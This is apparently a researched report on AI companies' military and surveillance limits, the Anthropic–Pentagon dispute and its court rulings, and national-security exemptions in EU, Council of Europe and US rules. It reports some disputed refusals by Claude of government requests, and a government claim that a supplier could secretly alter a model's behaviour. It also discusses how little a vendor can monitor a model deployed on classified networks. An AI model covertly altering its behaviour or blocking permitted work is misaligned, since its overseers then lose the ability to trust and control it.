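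Another member, Stefano Quintarelli, replied to Metzinger two days after publication on an Italian mailing list about internet policy, calling many of the op-ed's claims false and offensive. The group had worked by consensus and voted only once, on a minor point. Any member could have recorded a dissent or declined to sign, but nobody did, including Metzinger. When another subscriber asked whether the two phrases had been removed as Metzinger described, Quintarelli recalled that the group chose the wording by consensus from several options, after a few minutes' discussion and with no recorded dissent. By comparison, it had once spent two hours changing a "must" to a "should".

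The two accounts agree that the words were removed, but differ over whether industry forced the change. Quintarelli is right that Metzinger signed, but consensus is weak evidence of agreement when the alternative is to lose the document. Metzinger thought the guidelines were the best in the world despite everything, which was a good reason to sign a disappointing text. Quintarelli also wrote that Metzinger never raised these criticisms within the group and published them only on the day the guidelines came out. The second claim is wrong, because in slides dated 19 March, nearly three weeks earlier, Metzinger had already complained that the text no longer had any non-negotiable red lines and that industry dominated it.

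The group also deleted the draft's section on long-term risks, including superintelligence and conscious machines, but for a different reason. Klöver and Fanta report that two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to leave if it stayed in. In 2022 Quintarelli recalled that nearly all the members gave the subject about as much credit as chemtrails. With only a couple of members disagreeing, the group cut two pages and added a footnote, in which Quintarelli had changed "science fiction" to "unrealistic". Industry had no obvious need to push for this, because a broad majority, academics included, thought the risks weren't real. The footnote admits that some members saw it differently, while the final text has no such note about the red lines.

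Metzinger calls the wider pattern "ethics washing", defined in the slides as cultivating ethical debate to delay, avoid or replace regulation. There is some evidence of delay. The group's work on possible laws stopped in November 2018, for fear that the guidelines would be late, and Klöver and Fanta point out that this suited DIGITALEUROPE's members. The delay wasn't permanent, since the EU's AI Act of 2024 bans social scoring, which was on Metzinger's list.

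The Commission had its own interest in promoting European AI. In a 2021 interview with Forschung & Lehre, a German magazine for academics, Metzinger said the strategy was based on the idea that Europe was losing the technology race to the United States and China, and that ethically trustworthy AI could become its selling point. A government that wants to sell a product has reason to prefer guidelines that make the product look good over ones that rule parts of it out. Metzinger still thought the basic idea was exactly right.

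### When the incentives change later

A company can also make a commitment sincerely and later find it too expensive to keep. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, applies to AI companies the older idea that pressure from investors and competitors pulls firms with social aims towards profit. Its main cases are Anthropic and OpenAI, which both adopted unusual structures to protect their missions and both needed enormous sums. Within months of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, Microsoft had invested $10 billion in OpenAI.

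Drift explains why companies withdraw commitments better than it explains gaps in the first version. The later weakening need not be planned, so early drafts and sincere founders are weak evidence of what a commitment will look like in five years. If drift is the cause, commitments should loosen after a company takes on new investors or enters a new market, and in the areas those investors or customers care about.

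Keeping investors at a distance may not solve the problem. In a paper whose abstract LexBlog reproduces, Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard argue that OpenAI and Anthropic let self-appointed people decide how much profit to give up for the mission. They say the one earlier experiment they know of, at the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's when Unilever owned it, harmed investors and achieved the opposite of the mission. On this view, either investors or the people appointed to guard a commitment could weaken it.

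### Telling the motives apart

The same omission can have several causes, so evidence is useful when one explanation predicts it and another doesn't. Below, "exposure" means how much an organisation does, earns or risks in a given area.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Existing law covers the subject | The organisation adds the missing promise in countries where the law is weak | The same gap appears where no such law exists |
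| Lack of expertise | The organisation has no staff, data or research on the subject | It reports on the subject to investors, or sells services in it |
| Brevity | Longer texts by the same organisation fill the gap | A long text has room for trivial matters but not for this one |
| Copying | The text shares its headings and gaps with earlier ones, whatever the author's business | The author departs from the model only where it has money at stake |
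| Real disagreement | Drafts or footnotes record a dispute, and some objectors had nothing to gain | Only people with a financial stake objected |
| Self-interest | The gap is widest where exposure is highest, or opens after exposure grows | Organisations with no exposure have the same gap |

Research so far supports these explanations unevenly. Companies often repeat the law in their policies, which weakens the explanation that they leave out what the law already covers. DeepSeek's and Baidu's usage policies, for instance, closely follow Chinese rules that already applied to them. Limited expertise is a better explanation, since engineers who wrote about what they knew would produce the bias towards technically fixable problems that Hagendorff noticed. But a company that buys electricity for its own data centres can hardly claim ignorance about energy.

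Copying probably explains many of the omissions. *AI Ethics and Ordoliberalism 2.0* (Wörsdörfer, 2023) cites a 2020 survey by Fjeld and colleagues of 36 prominent documents from governments, companies, advocacy groups and others. All of them included fairness, 97% included privacy, 97% accountability and 94% transparency. Such similar lists from organisations with very different interests suggest that they started from each other's work, although they may have reached the same sensible conclusions separately. Dates and shared phrases could help to show which happened, since a copied list should resemble earlier ones in wording and order as well as in subject.

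Brevity is hard to separate from self-interest because a page limit can force a company to leave subjects out, and self-interest can influence which ones. If companies chose what to drop without regard to their own exposure to each subject, an oil company and a software company with equally short lists would be about as likely to drop energy. The surveys of AI principles didn't measure exposure, so they can't be used to test this.

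Corporate greed doesn't easily explain the omissions, because most guidelines from universities and NGOs had the same gaps. These organisations don't run the largest data centres, so their silence on energy in 2019 looks more like inattention or copying. Some of them take industry money, which weakens the comparison a little.

An omission that every organisation shares reveals little about any one organisation's motives. Comparing one company's commitments over time is more promising, because the author, the industry and usually the law stay the same while exposure changes. The limits that Google and Anthropic placed on military uses of their technology can be compared in this way. Securities filings can be used to test a claim of ignorance, since a company that warns its investors about a risk evidently knew of it. Neither kind of evidence shows what a drafter was thinking, but there are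 few innocent explanations when a company drops a promise just as it becomes expensive to keep, if the company has the expertise and space to include it and no law already covers the issue.

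## Company limits on military and surveillance use

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have each published limits on military uses of their AI. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense signed agreements with all three and with xAI, worth up to $200 million each. The limits predate these agreements, so readers can trace whether and how the wording changed as military work became worth more.

### Google's list of applications it would not pursue

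Google wrote its limits after employees protested its work for the Pentagon. In March 2018 Gizmodo reported that the company was supplying software to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to identify vehicles and people in drone footage. Several thousand employees signed a letter arguing that Google "should not be in the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. On 1 June the company told staff that it would not renew the contract. Six days later its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published Google's AI principles, which included a list headed "AI applications we will not pursue".

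Google's 2018 AI Principles listed four kinds of AI applications the company would not pursue: technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", and anything whose purpose went against widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Hagendorff found that it was unusual at the time for a company's list to mention military use.

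Google's wording was narrower than the heading. It ruled out weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury ...". That excludes a missile guidance system, but Maven is harder to classify because its software labels objects such as trucks in video, and somebody else decides whether to fire at them. Google could have argued that the clause allowed Maven, the project that prompted it, because the software's main purpose was image analysis. A critic could have replied that labelling targets directly facilitates injury. Only Google had the power to decide which reading applied. The clause also covers less as AI becomes more general, because a language model that can write emails, summarise intelligence reports and rank targets doesn't have injury as its principal purpose.

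The surveillance entry had a similar weakness. States routinely spy on each other and on their own residents, and they have agreed on few norms limiting it. Google could therefore have supplied a system that tracked millions of people if it judged that the system broke no accepted norm. Pichai also said that Google would continue some military work, including cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue, and that the list "may evolve".

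Even so, the list gave employees something to hold the company to. Google and Amazon have supplied cloud computing to the Israeli government since 2021 under a contract called Project Nimbus, and Google fired about 50 people in April 2024 after sit-ins against it. That year nearly 200 DeepMind employees argued in a letter that military contracts went against Google's stated principles.

On 4 February 2025 Google deleted its list of AI work it would turn down. James Manyika, a senior vice-president, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, introduced the new principles in a blog post. They argued that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that countries were competing to lead in it, and that democracies should lead, with companies and governments working together on AI that supports national security, among other aims. They didn't mention the deletion. Under the new text, Google's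 oversight should align with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, but those principles are no longer a ground for turning work down.

Google announced a contract for classified military AI in April 2026. The Intercept, a US news site, sued to obtain copies of the Pentagon's AI contracts, but by September the government had not released this one, so its exact terms are unknown. It probably allows any lawful use, since Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered in January that all Pentagon AI contracts do so.

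At least two DeepMind employees left over the deal. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (July 2026), Turner describes trying to stop the deal from inside the company. According to Turner, senior managers insisted that Google wouldn't cave, and then it signed quietly. Turner had also drafted red lines and oversight rules for government AI contracts. Experts in military and surveillance law reviewed them, but Google never evaluated them. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had joined in 2023 to work on routing power through electrical grids, also left. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that Liguori stopped work the day after the announcement, using sick leave and holiday, and resigned in October over Google's contracts with the American and Israeli militaries.

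Turner also reports that Hassabis insisted after the signing that Google's AI principles "haven't changed". That can be true only if the comparison starts in February 2025, when Google removed the part that might have prevented it from signing in 2026.

Google may have dropped the list for commercial reasons. It signed its $200 million contract five months later, and three of the innocent explanations for an omission look weak here, because the company had the expertise and the room to write a military clause and no US statute bans autonomous weapons. But $200 million is less than 0.1% of Alphabet's annual revenue. A more plausible commercial motive is the Pentagon's cloud business, a deal of up to $9 billion that Google has shared with Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle since 2022. Google's leaders may also simply have changed their minds about whether democracies need their help. Either motive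 could have led Google to delete the list, so the deletion alone doesn't show which one it was.

### OpenAI's ban on "military and warfare"

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned activity with a high risk of physical harm, and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. On 10 January the company published a rewritten policy that barred users from harming themselves or others. It still listed developing or using weapons as an example, but dropped "military and warfare". The Intercept reported the change two days later.

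OpenAI said it had rewritten the policy to make it clearer. A spokesperson told The Intercept that a principle like not harming others was broad but easy to grasp. The company also said that some national-security work fitted its mission, such as the cybersecurity tools it was building with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

Only the second explanation accounts for the deletion, because "military and warfare" was already clear. The old ban was also broader than the new text, because it depended on who the customer was. It prevented an army from using the model even to schedule truck repairs. The new text allowed that, and whether an army could use the model to help choose targets depended on how OpenAI interpreted "harm". In December 2024 OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, a weapons company, on defences against drones, and in 2025 it received a Pentagon contract.

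The Intercept obtained that contract, among others, through its lawsuit. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, describes more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, covering the July 2025 agreements with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI and their later amendments. The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", for uses ranging from logistics to intelligence and "warfighting". All four agreements also provide for the company and the military to exchange information, so the developers were doing more than selling a licence.

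The four companies had very different published positions on military use. Google had just deleted its list of prohibited uses, OpenAI had dropped its prohibited category for military use, and Anthropic still prohibited two military uses. But all four agreed to the same purpose and the same price ceiling.

OpenAI reached a further agreement with the Pentagon, for classified networks, on the day the Pentagon broke with Anthropic in February 2026. OpenAI's published account of the deal lists three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions. But the contract language it published lets the Pentagon use the system for all lawful purposes, and bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

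OpenAI's limit on autonomous weapons depends on Pentagon policy, which the Pentagon can rewrite. That policy calls for appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force, which is looser than a ban. Within days, after criticism, OpenAI added that the Pentagon would not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from commercial sellers. This addition is stronger because it covers a practice that the law may allow.

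In an internal memo that leaked, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater." He was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI was a rival that had just won the business. The Intercept published a companion article about OpenAI's contract, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*. Such a request matters because a model trained to refuse can block uses the company never hears about.

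### Anthropic's two limits

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The most detailed public account of the terms of use is the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by Judge Rita Lin in Anthropic's lawsuit against the government. The Pentagon's suppliers agreed to a special usage policy with fewer restrictions than the commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The policy always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

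Anthropic's limits do not cover mass surveillance of people who aren't American or surveillance of an individual American. The material before the courts described autonomous warfare as a model identifying a target, determining that the conditions for attack are met, and launching the strike. If Claude did the first two and a person approved the launch, the limit on autonomous warfare would probably not apply. The policy also did not stop the military from using Claude during operations.

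In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept a clause that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its limits on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei said that Claude could not yet carry out such warfare reliably and that a mistake could be grave. He also said Anthropic believed that AI made possible a kind of surveillance that existing statutes were not written to address. The company also argued that giving up the limits would contradict its founding purpose.

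Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. According to the undisputed account of one of Anthropic's representatives, Hegseth called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Department. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise the Pentagon would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, since one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential to national security.

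Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the label and said that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation followed in early March. Congress had written the supply-chain laws to stop saboteurs from tampering with government computer systems.

Anthropic estimated that the measures, if they stood, could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers told the company they were worried about being associated with it. Anthropic kept the two limits when they became expensive, which makes them a much better signal than a list of values. The signal covers only those two limits, because the company had already agreed to drop most of the others. Pentagon officials accused Anthropic of using the negotiations for its own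 public relations.

### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because, according to its appeal brief, the government had used two different statutes, each with its own route for review. The company won in the first court and lost in the second, the D.C. Circuit (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026).

| | Northern District of California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
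|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on national-security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the government acted | Largely to punish public criticism | Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Free speech | Unlawful retaliation | No violation |
| Notice and chance to respond | Government should have given them beforehand | Prompt notice and a fair chance to contest |
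| Result | Anthropic won on most claims | Anthropic lost, 2-1 |

The split is partly due to differences between the statutes. It's easier to show that "any person" might manipulate a product than that an "adversary" might subvert one, and Lin found that Anthropic did not meet the narrower definition. But the judges also disagreed about why the government acted, which the statutory differences don't explain.

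The two courts also drew different conclusions from the same incidents. The D.C. Circuit majority relied on evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. In the California case, the incident the government kept citing involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Lin noted that Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. The D.C. Circuit majority also cited a dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an overseas military operation, which left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. According to the Northern District of California, the dispute began when an unnamed Anthropic executive commented to a software supplier, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the label was applied that the company had no objection.

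Lin found it hard to believe that the government feared sabotage. On 4 March, after Hegseth had signed the designation, the Pentagon's negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close". In April Anthropic was briefing agencies on Mythos, its newest model, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun using it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, so its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust Anthropic.

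The D.C. Circuit majority reasoned that a company gives the military a real reason to doubt that its tool will work as intended when it trains restrictions into its model and is in an ongoing dispute over what its contract prohibits. The majority did not need to find that Anthropic was malicious. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the majority's view that the President and the Secretary of War must decide how to balance the competing risks.

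Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The judges disagreed about whether Anthropic fits the 2018 Act's definition of a supply chain risk, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Henderson had already criticised Hegseth's decision at the May hearing, Bloomberg Government reported in *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

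Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a comment from a technology trade association, makes a similar complaint. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) objects that the panel relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's words pointed to a narrower kind of threat.

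The court had not ruled on the request by late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it, because the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the exclusion under the 2018 Act stands despite Anthropic's win in California.

Neither case could have restored Anthropic's limits. Lin accepted that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI supplier, and the dispute was over how far the government may go in punishing a company it has stopped buying from.

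### How a contract takes over from a published policy

An intelligence analyst might want an AI model to reconstruct the movements of everyone who attended a protest, using phone-location data the agency bought from a broker.

The surveillance limits in Anthropic's public *Usage Policy* cover stored data as well as live tracking, so an ordinary customer who violated them could lose their account.

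Unlike an ordinary customer, however, the agency has a negotiated contract, directly or through a supplier, which can carry its own usage rules. Under the terms that Anthropic gave the Pentagon, the analyst's request is forbidden only if it counts as mass surveillance of Americans. The public usage policy no longer settles whether a crowd of five thousand counts, so the two parties would have to work that out between them.

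If "any lawful use" replaces that limit, the question becomes whether a statute or court decision forbids the analysis. The government's own lawyers would answer it first, and perhaps nobody else would. US intelligence agencies have bought data of this kind for years without warrants, on the view that they may buy what anybody else can buy. OpenAI's added clause on purchased data seems to rule out the request, provided that the surveillance is "intentional", but a contract with only the lawful-use wording would not.

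Finally, the analyst might be using the model on a classified network. The Northern District of California found that Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts, and can't alter or shut down a model once the military has it. A monitoring tool scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic has no access to the scores. The court called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit" that the company cannot enforce by technical means. So if the analyst went ahead, Anthropic and the people at the protest probably wouldn't find out.

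None of this would show in the company's public policy, even to someone who compared old and new versions. The documents Biddle and The Intercept obtained are therefore unusually valuable, but getting them took a lawsuit, the government blacked out much of the text, and the only classified-network contract in the set was OpenAI's.

Training is the exception, because a model taught to refuse certain requests keeps that training on the classified network. This helps explain why the dispute became so bitter. Michael argued in a memo that the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party", and government lawyers later wrote that Anthropic could secretly change a model's behaviour before delivery to suit its own moral judgments. Anthropic answered that the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test every new model before they approve it. Testing can catch refusals of ordinary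 work, but it is less likely to catch refusals that occur only in rare circumstances.

### Should a company decide?

One argument for leaving military limits out of company commitments is that elected officials should set them. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law or cut funding, but almost nobody can vote out the head of an AI company. Amodei accepted part of this argument and wrote that the Department of War, "not private companies, makes military decisions". People who hold this view would ask Congress to update surveillance law if it is out of date.

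In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) adds the practical argument that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. Thayer, who also filed the only outside brief supporting the government that the D.C. Circuit lists, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. Michael testified that Anthropic had offered in December 2025 to consider exceptions if the Pentagon called in real time to ask. Few commanders would want to make that call during an attack, but Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in military decisions.

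Another, less discussed argument for publishing no limit is that a company can't know whether it is keeping its promise to the public if it can't see how the military uses its model. On this view, silence is more honest than a limit nobody can check. But an unenforced clause can still be useful, because military lawyers have to read it, officials who object can cite it, and the company can act on it if a breach leaks.

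The main objection to "any lawful use" is about who decides what is lawful. A supplier that accepts the phrase accepts the executive branch's reading of the law, which is sometimes set out in opinions the public can't see, and courts rarely review secret programmes. This secrecy matters because democratic authority depends on voters finding out what the government does. Governments also widen what counts as lawful by writing exemptions for themselves into their AI rules. The law was also written before one analyst with a model could do the work of a large surveillance staff.

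Suppliers also know things about their products that generals and voters don't. When Amodei wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, he was making a claim about a product, as an engineer does when refusing to certify a bridge for heavier traffic. It would be strange to treat that as a seizure of military power. Anthropic's other reason, that some uses could undermine democratic values even if they worked perfectly, is a political judgment, so the objection that companies shouldn't make such decisions for a democracy has more force against it. Better models will eventually weaken the reliability argument but not the one about values.

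Thayer and Amodei agree that a company may stop supplying the Pentagon, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. They disagree about whether a company can keep supplying it while setting conditions on use. Most suppliers set conditions through warranties and licence terms. The Pentagon replies that an AI model may soon be part of every weapon and every intelligence report, so a supplier's conditions would restrict the whole military.

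That reply would be stronger if the Pentagon had only one possible supplier. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many, and the government could have chosen another without applying the label. In court briefs, employees of OpenAI and Google sided with Anthropic, a competitor, and 38 people who work in AI warned that the government's measures would discourage professionals from discussing the technology's dangers. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, signed one of the briefs, according to Turner. Google signed its own classified contract weeks later.

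## National-security exemptions in governments' own rules

A contract that allows "any lawful use" leaves the law to set the limits. The main AI rules that governments have written in Europe and the United States since 2024 all exempt national security, though in different words. An exemption means only that one set of rules doesn't apply to an activity, not that the activity is authorised. Its effect therefore depends on which other rules remain and on who decides what counts as national security.

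### The EU AI Act

Article 2(3) of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) leaves member states' powers over national security untouched. It also excludes AI systems insofar as anyone sells or uses them exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, "regardless of the type of entity". The exclusion therefore covers a contractor that runs such a system for an intelligence service, as well as the service itself.

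The words "in so far" make the exclusion depend on how a system is used. Suppose a city's cameras can match the faces in a passing march against a watchlist. If the police are looking for a murder suspect, that is law enforcement, and Article 5 applies. It bans police from using real-time facial recognition in public places, with exceptions for finding missing people and victims of certain crimes, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and locating suspects in 16 types of serious crime. To use an exception, the police need approval from a court or an independent authority, though in an emergency this can come afterwards. They must also assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system. If a security service uses the same cameras to look for foreign agents, the Act does not require it to do any of this.

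Other bans in Article 5 also leave room for police use. The ban on using AI to read people's emotions applies to employers and schools, but not to police or border authorities. The ban on predicting who will commit a crime covers only predictions based solely on profiling or personality traits, so police may use a system that supports a human assessment based on facts. In both cases police are still subject to the rest of the Act, whereas under the national-security exemption in Article 2(3) none of it applies.

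Other EU law still applies to some of the activity that the AI Act excludes. In *The AI Act National Security Exception*, an essay for the legal site Verfassungsblog, Vogiatzoglou explains that EU data-protection law also excludes national security, but that the EU's Court of Justice reads the exclusion narrowly. EU law does not govern surveillance that a state carries out entirely by itself, but the court can review measures that impose duties on private companies in a field EU law covers, such as an order to store customers' data. It is less clear whether the court could review a security service's purchase of a system from a willing company, because the state has imposed no duty on the company.

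A national government initially decides whether a use of AI counts as national security. The EU AI Act has no procedure for checking that claim beforehand, so any challenge has to come later, in court. The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since the summer, amended the Act to make it simpler for companies and authorities to carry out.

### Who asked for the EU exemptions

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, exempted only AI for exclusively military purposes. Member states added national security through the Council of the EU, where their ambassadors negotiate laws in private. *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025), by the journalists' group Investigate Europe, draws on more than 100 documents from those meetings. According to the minutes of 18 November 2022, France's representative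 said that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria supported France at a later meeting. A European Parliament source who took part in the negotiations called the exemption one of the toughest battles and said "we lost it".

The official reason for the exclusion is that the EU lacks the power to regulate national security. *Recital 24*, the Act's explanatory passage on the exclusion (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu), cites Article 4(2) of the EU treaty, which leaves national security solely to member states. For defence, it adds that public international law is the more suitable framework. This is a good reason to leave out armies and intelligence agencies, but if the treaty already kept the EU out, it is less clear why France had to insist on the clause "at all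 costs". A government could reasonably want to avoid years of litigation over the boundary. It could also want a broader exemption than the treaty gives, since the Court of Justice reads the treaty exemption narrowly and the Act's exclusion expressly includes private entities.

Governments defended the police exceptions by arguing from operational need. Limits on the EU's treaty powers can't explain these exceptions, because the EU already legislates on policing, including how police handle personal data. In November 2023 France wrote that it was important to be able to search for a person expressing a religious belief or political opinion, for example by wearing a badge, when that person was involved in violent extremism or posed a terrorist risk. Greece wanted prisons and border zones left out of any ban. Spain's ambassador called predictive policing an important tool.

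Some of these governments had a direct stake. Spain and the Netherlands were the only member states that admitted to using predictive policing, and the Netherlands also criticised wider bans on police use. Greece is one of the main arrival points for migrants to Europe. France had already approved AI video surveillance for the Paris Olympics. It also warned the other ambassadors that companies might move to regions where fundamental rights "did not play a role", a concern about industry that has little to do with counter-terrorism. Maggiore and colleagues asked the governments of France, Greece, Portugal and Italy for comment and had received no reply by publication.

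In 2022 the Czech government, which then chaired the Council's meetings, also sought more secrecy by adding an exception for "sensitive operational data" to several articles on transparency. Statewatch, a group that monitors civil liberties in Europe, asked in *Council Presidency seeks more secrecy over police use of AI technology* whether this would hide only the data or also the algorithms that use it. Police have a good reason not to publish the names on a watchlist, but that reason doesn't justify hiding the existence of the system.

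### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe (2024), a human-rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty's exemption for national defence is stronger than its exemption for national security. Under Article 3(2), a state need not apply the treaty to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", on the understanding that those activities comply with international human-rights law and respect democratic institutions. Article 3(4) excludes national defence from the treaty without any such understanding.

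The convention's "related to" is looser than the EU's "exclusively for". A border database used for both immigration checks and counter-terrorism is related to national security but doesn't serve it exclusively. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024), an analysis on an international-law blog, calls Article 3(2) a "blanket exemption" and notes that the treaty's explanatory report extends it to every type of entity.

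The defence exemption has an innocent explanation, which is that the Council of Europe's founding Statute keeps defence outside the organisation's remit. The European Commission (2025) pointed this out when it proposed that the EU join the treaty. No such rule covers national security, and the organisation's court, the European Court of Human Rights, has ruled on secret surveillance for decades. In 2021 it found that the United Kingdom's bulk interception of communications had violated the right to privacy. Member states remain under the court's jurisdiction whatever the AI treaty exempts, but non-members that signed the treaty, such as the United States, are not under it.

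The treaty is looser on private companies than on public authorities. Each state must apply it to its public bodies and to companies acting for them. For other companies, a state must only "address risks and impacts", either by applying the treaty's principles or by taking "other appropriate measures", and it may change its choice at any time. Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* links the treaty's scope for public and private actors to its negotiation by states as an international treaty within the Council of Europe. A state must publicly declare how it will deal with companies, but it doesn't have to declare when it relies on the national-security exemption.

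### US rules for federal agencies

The US government's main rules for its own use of AI come from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies. The central document, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, requires agencies to follow minimum risk-management practices for "high-impact" AI and to stop using a system if they can't properly reduce its risks. The memo does not cover AI used as a component of a National Security System. The companion memo on buying AI has the same exemption, according to the law firm Hunton's summary, *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), agencies also leave such systems, and everything within the intelligence agencies, out of their AI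 inventories.

Congress defined "National Security System" to include classified systems and systems for intelligence, military command and weapons, but not routine business software such as payroll. The exemption therefore depends more on the system than on the agency. An AI tool that processes the Pentagon's payroll could fall under M-25-21, while one on a classified network at the Department of Energy would not.

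Agencies apply the definition to their own systems. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) requires each agency to keep an inventory of its National Security Systems and make it available to the director of the National Security Agency. It also orders a working group to determine which civilian agency systems belong in the inventory. The committee in charge consists of officials from the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and OMB, so nobody outside the executive branch has a say.

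OMB justifies the exemption by saying that other policies govern these systems. A footnote to M-25-21 names some of those policies, including the Pentagon's Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, the intelligence agencies' ethics principles, and Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons. This is the "existing law covers it" explanation applied to policy, and for a while it was convincing. Under the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), every federal use of AI would be governed by either the civilian memo or the framework. The framework also prohibited some uses, such as removing a human from decisions about launching nuclear weapons.

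President Trump rescinded the 2024 rules on 5 June 2026 through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The memorandum ordered a new policy for AI in National Security Systems, an update to Directive 3000.09 and a classified annex, all within 90 days, by 3 September. The new policy was to match M-25-21 "to the extent appropriate". Neither the policy nor the updated directive appears to have become public by early December.

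| US text | Status in early December 2026 | Does it govern national-security AI? |
|---|---|---|
| OMB's memo M-25-21 | In force | No |
| 2024 national-security framework | Rescinded in June 2026 | It did, with prohibited uses |
| NSPM-11 | In force | Yes, through general policy |
| New policy for National Security Systems | Due in September, apparently unpublished | It should |
| Directive 3000.09 | 2023 version, with an update overdue | Only for autonomy in weapons |

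The Constitution, surveillance statutes and the law of armed conflict still apply, but the memorandum adds few limits to them. It forbids national-security agencies to use AI for censorship, ideological bias or "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", the last of which was already illegal. It creates no right enforceable in court. Its terms for suppliers are much firmer. Agencies must make sure that no company can block the use of an AI system, degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, although they may grant waivers of up to a year.

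Reactions differ on how much the memorandum loosens the rules. EPIC, a privacy group, complained in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum gives agencies little information on how to protect constitutional rights. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, rejects the label of deregulation and reads the memorandum as an attempt to manage the government's dependence on AI it doesn't own. Both can be right, because the government has a real problem with suppliers and addressed it first, leaving the rules on its own conduct for later.

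### Defence ministries' own principles

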